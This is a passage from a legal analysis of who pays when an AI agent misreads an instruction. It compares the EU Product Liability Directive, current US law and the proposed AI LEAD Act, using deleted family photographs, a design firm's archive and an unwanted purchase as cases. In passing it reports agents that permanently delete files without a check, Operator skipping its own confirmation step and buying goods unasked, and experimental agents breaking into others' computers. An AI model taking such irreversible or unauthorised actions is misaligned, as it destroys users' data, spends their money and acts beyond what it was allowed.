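Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software is installed on the customer's computer or runs in the cloud as a subscription service. A developer therefore cannot avoid product liability by calling its agent a service, as OpenAI has tried to do with ChatGPT in American courts. Information is not a product, however, so a claim like Jake Moffatt's over a chatbot's wrong answer would be harder to bring under the directive than a claim over deleted data.

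The manufacturer has to pay, and Article 4(10) defines "manufacturer" broadly to cover whoever developed the agent and whoever put a name or trademark on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade press article, points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if another firm built it.

When one company made the model and another built the agent around it, both can be liable for the whole loss. But the model's developer has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect came from the design of the finished agent, so the agent's builder would usually be liable for a missing preview. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, so the father should not have to sue in California.

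Noncommercial open-source software is exempt. A company that builds a commercial agent on a free model still answers for defects in that model.

The deployer owes nothing under the directive merely for using an agent. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser, who does not become a manufacturer by preparing clients' letters with ChatGPT. The design firm is in the same position. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service or supplies it to others. Like the AI LEAD Act, the directive does not cover a careless deployer that modifies nothing, so its victims must rely on national law.

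### The safety that people are entitled to expect

A product is defective under Article 7(1) if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. Under Recital 30, the standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected. The test resembles the American consumer expectations test, and a claimant does not have to design a safer agent and estimate its cost.

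A ten-cent holding folder would still be useful evidence, because people can reasonably expect a cheap and familiar precaution. But under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The father could not win just by showing that a rival's agent keeps deleted files for a month. He would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a similar safeguard, which is easy enough because trash folders are familiar.

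Recital 30 separates safety from fitness for use, so an agent that sorts photographs badly is a poor product but not a defective one. A developer might use this distinction to argue that its agent deleted files when told to delete files, and that any failure was one of quality, not safety. But destroying photographs is different, because the directive's own example of a loss that deserves compensation is "digital files deleted from a hard drive".

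Article 7(2)(b) brings the user's loose wording into the test by requiring courts to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to recital 31, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A user who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it has much the same lapse. Such lapses were common in Anthropic's experiment, so a developer could hardly call them unforeseeable. Ordinary vagueness should count as foreseeable use for the same reason.

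Warnings protect a developer even less than they do in the United States. Under the same recital, a developer cannot make a defective product safe by attaching a warning, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. *Uniroyal Goodrich* led to a similar result in Texas, but there the claimant had shown that a safer tyre was feasible, whereas the European test remains what safety the public may expect. How the developer presents the product affects that expectation, so a preview that reads "this will permanently delete 4,112 files" would help the developer a good deal, both as information and as part of the design.

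### Behaviour that nobody planned

American developers can argue that no engineer chose the reading that caused the loss. Article 7(2)(c) of the directive makes that argument harder in the EU, because it requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release affects its safety. Recital 32 goes further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to act in unexpected ways should still be liable for the harm it causes.

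This sentence is in a recital, which guides the interpretation of the articles and does not create a separate rule, so the father would still have to show a defect. Many agents also don't learn from each customer after release but change when the developer updates them, which the directive covers separately. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release, but Article 11(2) removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, including software it can update. A developer whose June update removed a confirmation step could not defend itself by proving that the agent had been safe in January.

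Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It should rarely help with misreadings, because OpenAI was already discussing them in early 2025. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's tracker last updated in August 2026, lists nine countries whose laws or bills keep this defence, including Germany. Finland's bill leaves it out.

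The directive is still less strict than the rule Gabriel Weil and others want. Once a court has found a defect, the developer is liable however careful it was, but it doesn't have to pay for every misreading. If an agent deletes an archive despite a clear preview and a holding folder, a court could well decide that the public was not entitled to expect more, and the victim would bear the loss.

### Getting the evidence

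The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is hard when the developer holds the interaction log, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

A claimant who can make the claim plausible may ask the court to order disclosure under Article 9. If the court agrees, the developer must hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect its trade secrets. Under Recital 42, the developer may also have to compile existing records into a new document. Article 9(6) lets the court require that evidence be presented understandably, so a father who received a million lines of raw log could ask for a readable version.

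The developer could also seek disclosure of the father's messages from that week. One that read "finally getting rid of all the old pictures" would damage his claim that he meant only the blurred duplicates. This gives developers some protection against users who regret an instruction and then call it a misreading.

Article 10 lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

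- The agent is defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The agent is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of damage.
- The agent is defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A misreading is seldom so obvious, because the wording allowed it, though an agent that skips its own confirmation step, as Operator did with the eggs, comes closer.
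- The defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Lost files are typical of an agent that erases without checking.
- The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is missing is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

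The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. If the claim is that a preview would have saved the photographs, the developer might produce records suggesting that the father never read previews.

American claimants already have wide powers to demand documents before trial, so disclosure will change more in Europe than it would in the United States. The two systems differ more in what happens when evidence is not produced. The US federal rule on lost electronic records requires proof of intent before a court can presume that a missing log was unfavorable to the party that lost it. Under Article 10, a court presumes the product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, whatever the motive.

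But a developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days may escape that presumption too, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log that no longer exists. The father would have to argue that the missing log made proof excessively difficult. A court could accept this, since technical complexity is a leading cause of such difficulty under the directive, but not the only one.

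The answer may also vary by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own. The courts may have to decide whether the lower threshold is allowed.

### The user's fault and the developer's terms

Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse an award if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A vague instruction could count as fault in the same way. The directive has no formula for the reduction and no cut-off at 50%, so national courts will decide how much to reduce an award and when to refuse it.

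Under Article 13(1), a third party's fault does not reduce the victim's award. The design firm's client did not write the instruction, so the owner's vague wording could not reduce what the developer owed the client. The developer could then try to recover a share from the owner under national law.

Article 15 prevents the developer from using its terms of service against the injured person, so a cap of $240, or any other amount, would not affect the father's claim. Member states may not cap liability either.

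Article 15's protection applies only "in relation to the injured person", and the design firm is not an injured person in the directive's sense. If the firm had agreed to repay the developer for claims by third parties, Article 15 would not cancel that promise. The client would get the full amount from the developer, and the developer could then recover it from the firm, unless national contract law prevented this.

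### Which losses count

Article 6 contains a closed list of the types of damage for which a victim can recover. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that "are not used for professional purposes".

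The list is stricter about data than about objects. If an agent ruined a laptop that a teacher used for both work and personal purposes, the directive would cover the laptop but not a document on it that the teacher used for both. A personal photograph could likewise lose coverage once its owner puts it on a business website. Recital 22 excludes data with any professional use in order to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

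If the damage qualifies, the victim can claim all the resulting financial loss, including the cost of recovering the data. Januschewsky notes that the new rules drop the old €500 deductible for property damage. Recital 20 suggests that there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists. Payment for distress depends on national law.

Under the directive, purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to a claim, so Fowler and Heyneman would be in the same position as under the American economic loss rule. But the directive lists data separately from property, which avoids the American argument over whether files are property. Once a legislature has listed data separately, it matters little how the loss is classified. The Swedish bill, according to Sveriges riksdag, classifies the loss of data as pure economic loss and still provides compensation for it.

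### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have been more useful to the design firm. It would have helped people and companies who sued under national rules on fault. If a claimant showed that a developer or deployer had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's behavior. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes software for screening job applicants.

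An agent that tidies folders would rarely be high-risk, so the owner could not have used the disclosure rule. The presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. That would have helped with an obscure failure inside a model, but the archive's owner has a simpler argument, that a check was missing. The proposal also let each country decide which losses count. It would have made the owner's lawsuit somewhat easier without deciding who should bear the $40,000.

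The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying in its work programme that it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

In July 2025, Andrea Bertolini's study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended instead making a single party strictly liable for harm from a high-risk system. Victims would not have to prove fault or identify which company in a long chain had caused the problem. This is close to what Weil wants for third parties, and it would suit an accident involving a dangerous system. It would change nothing for an ordinary office agent, because this proposal, too, covers only high-risk systems.

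The Parliament returned to the argument in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability law that also covers testing and development.

Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap in the Product Liability Directive. Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer that proves it had not put the product on the market or into service, which could protect a company whose experimental agents break into someone else's computers. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly says that neither people nor businesses in Europe are fully protected when such experiments go wrong. But a misread instruction normally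 involves an agent that a customer is already using, so closing this gap would do little for the design firm.

### What national law still decides

Article 2(4) of the directive preserves claims in contract and claims based on fault. In practice, the design firm has only these claims against the developer, and the results will differ by country. French law can compensate a purely financial loss caused by someone's fault. German tort law mostly protects specific interests such as health and property, so a German claimant who has lost only money generally needs a contract or a special rule.

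National law also governs claims against deployers. If an airline's AI agent misreads a passenger's request and cancels the wrong flight, the passenger will probably sue the airline for breach of contract.

The AI Act adds some duties whose breach could serve as evidence of fault. Deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not itself require a deployer that breaches these duties to compensate anyone. The duties also won't apply to most office and shopping agents, and Stanciuc notes that a package of amendments has delayed a core part of the Act.

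### Four losses compared

The table applies the EU rules, existing US law and the AI LEAD Act to the archive, the client's files and two private losses. In the first private case, a father tells an agent to "clear out the old photos". He means blurred duplicates, but the agent permanently deletes 15 years of family pictures, and a data recovery firm charges him $1,500 to get them back. In the second, an agent buys something when its user only wanted to know the price, as Operator did.

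In each deletion, the agent had no check before erasing files. The European cases assume that the agent went on sale in 2027 in a country that has put the directive into its law.

| Loss | Rules | Who can sue whom | What the claimant must prove | Which losses count | Effect of the vague instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's archive | EU | The firm can sue the developer, but only under national law | Breach of contract or fault | Depends on the country and the contract | May reduce the award |
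| | US now | The firm can sue the developer | A defect or carelessness, and that files count as property | The archive, up to the contract's cap | Reduces the award, or defeats it above a cut-off in most states |
| | AI LEAD Act | The owner can sue the developer, but perhaps not through a company | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Financial loss, probably without a cap | Unclear, but should not defeat the claim |
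| Client's files | EU | A private client may be able to sue the developer; any client can try suing the firm under national law | A defect, with the help of presumptions; fault or breach of contract against the firm | The files, unless they count as professional data | Does not reduce what the developer owes |
| | US now | The client can sue the developer, the firm or both | A defect or carelessness | Files the client owned, but usually not money alone | Affects how the developer and the firm share the cost |
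| | AI LEAD Act | An individual client can sue the developer, and the firm if the developer cannot pay | The same as for the archive | Financial loss | Does not by itself make the firm liable under the bill |
| Family photographs | EU | The father can sue the developer, or the importer of a foreign agent | A defect, with the help of presumptions | The $1,500, without a cap | May reduce the award |
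| | US now | The father can sue the developer | A defect or carelessness, and that files count as property | The $1,500, up to the contract's cap | Reduces the award, or defeats it above a cut-off in most states |
| | AI LEAD Act | The father can sue the developer | The same as for the archive | The $1,500, probably without a cap | Unclear, but should not defeat the claim |
| Unwanted purchase | EU | The user can often return the goods to the shop; a claim against the developer needs national law | Nothing, for a return in time | The price | None, for a return |
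| | US now | The user can sue the developer under their contract | Breach of contract | The price, if the terms allow it | The terms may make the user responsible |
| | AI LEAD Act | The user can sue the developer | Most easily, a broken promise to ask first | The price, and possibly legal costs | Matters little if the agent skipped a promised check |

### Why the firm does badly in Europe

In theory, the firm is better off under American law. It can bring a tort claim for its lost archive, and some American courts might treat the files as property. Under the directive, it has no claim. A freelance designer who works alone would have no claim either, because the files are for work, even though the designer is an individual.

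The American advantage may be worth only $240 in practice, if the court enforces the cap in OpenAI's terms for individuals. A European firm suing in contract would face a similar cap. Whether a court would enforce it depends on how strictly national law treats standard terms between businesses.

The AI LEAD Act would make the largest difference, because an owner who could sue as an individual might recover most or all of the $40,000. No other rule in the table offers a small business a comparable recovery. This is odd, because a five-person firm is often no better than a family at judging what an agent will do.

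### Whose work the client's files were for

If the client is a company, the directive gives it no claim. Suppose instead that the client is a private person, a retired woman who hired the firm to design a book of family letters, and that the firm's archive held the only scans. The letters are not professional data, but the design firm was using the scans in its business.

Article 6 does not specify whose professional purposes matter. A developer would point out that the scans were literally "used for professional purposes", and that recital 22 excludes such data even when it is also used for other purposes. The woman would answer that the directive exists to protect people like her, and that her own use should decide. Her reading better fits the directive's purpose, but the developer's fits its wording, and if courts adopt the developer's reading, people will lose protection for any data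 they give to a photographer, an accountant or a doctor.

If she wins that point, the developer owes her the full amount whatever the owner typed. In that respect she is better off than under current American law, where her award depends on how a state divides liability among several wrongdoers.

A firm that has already compensated her can also bring her claim against the developer under Article 5(2), if a contract or national law transfers the claim to the firm. The developer could still ask the firm for a contribution.

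The systems also differ if the developer goes bankrupt. Under the AI LEAD Act, the design firm, as the deployer, could be held liable in the developer's place. The directive does not transfer the developer's liability to the user. The woman could claim against an importer, if there is one, and Article 8(5) allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who find nobody able to pay.

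### The father's $1,500

The father has the clearest claim under the EU rules. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), a German technology site's article on the new law, reports that consumers can now claim for lost data. The father does not have to persuade a judge that software is a product or that photographs on a disk are property, and the terms of service cannot reduce his award.

An American father on a $20 plan could lose $1,500 and recover at most $240, even if he won every argument about the agent's design. This difference comes entirely from his contract with OpenAI, and the AI LEAD Act would probably remove it.

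The two systems could also treat his vague instruction differently. If a court puts 40% of the fault on him, both might start from an award of $900, before the American cap is applied. If it puts 55% on him, most American states give him nothing, while a European court could still award $675. The directive also allows the European court to refuse the claim, but no rule requires it to do so at a particular percentage.

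The father would recover little under either system if the pictures are gone for good. Old family photographs have almost no market value, and American courts usually decline to award damages for sentimental value. In Europe, whether he is compensated for that kind of loss depends on national law. If the pictures can be recovered, the bill for recovering them is evidence of a financial loss, so he may receive more than if they were gone for good.

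His claim may still be too small to justify a lawyer. The directive allows representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many consumers. If one bad update had erased thousands of people's photographs, such an action could be their only realistic way to recover compensation. OpenAI's American terms, by contrast, exclude class actions.

### Sending the purchase back

European product liability law does not cover the unwanted purchase, and banks are unlikely to cover it voluntarily. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses.

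But European consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether or not AI was involved. If an agent orders headphones that its user only wanted priced, the user can send them back, usually paying just the postage, and nobody has to decide what "find" meant. American law has no general equivalent for online orders, although many shops accept returns voluntarily.

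Fowler could not have used the right even in Europe, because it does not cover food that spoils quickly. It also excludes hotel rooms and flights for particular dates, which are among the things people most want agents to book. Sebastian Heyneman could not have used it for the Davos sponsorship either, because he was acting for his business. He would have had to argue, as in the United States, that the agent's promise was not his.
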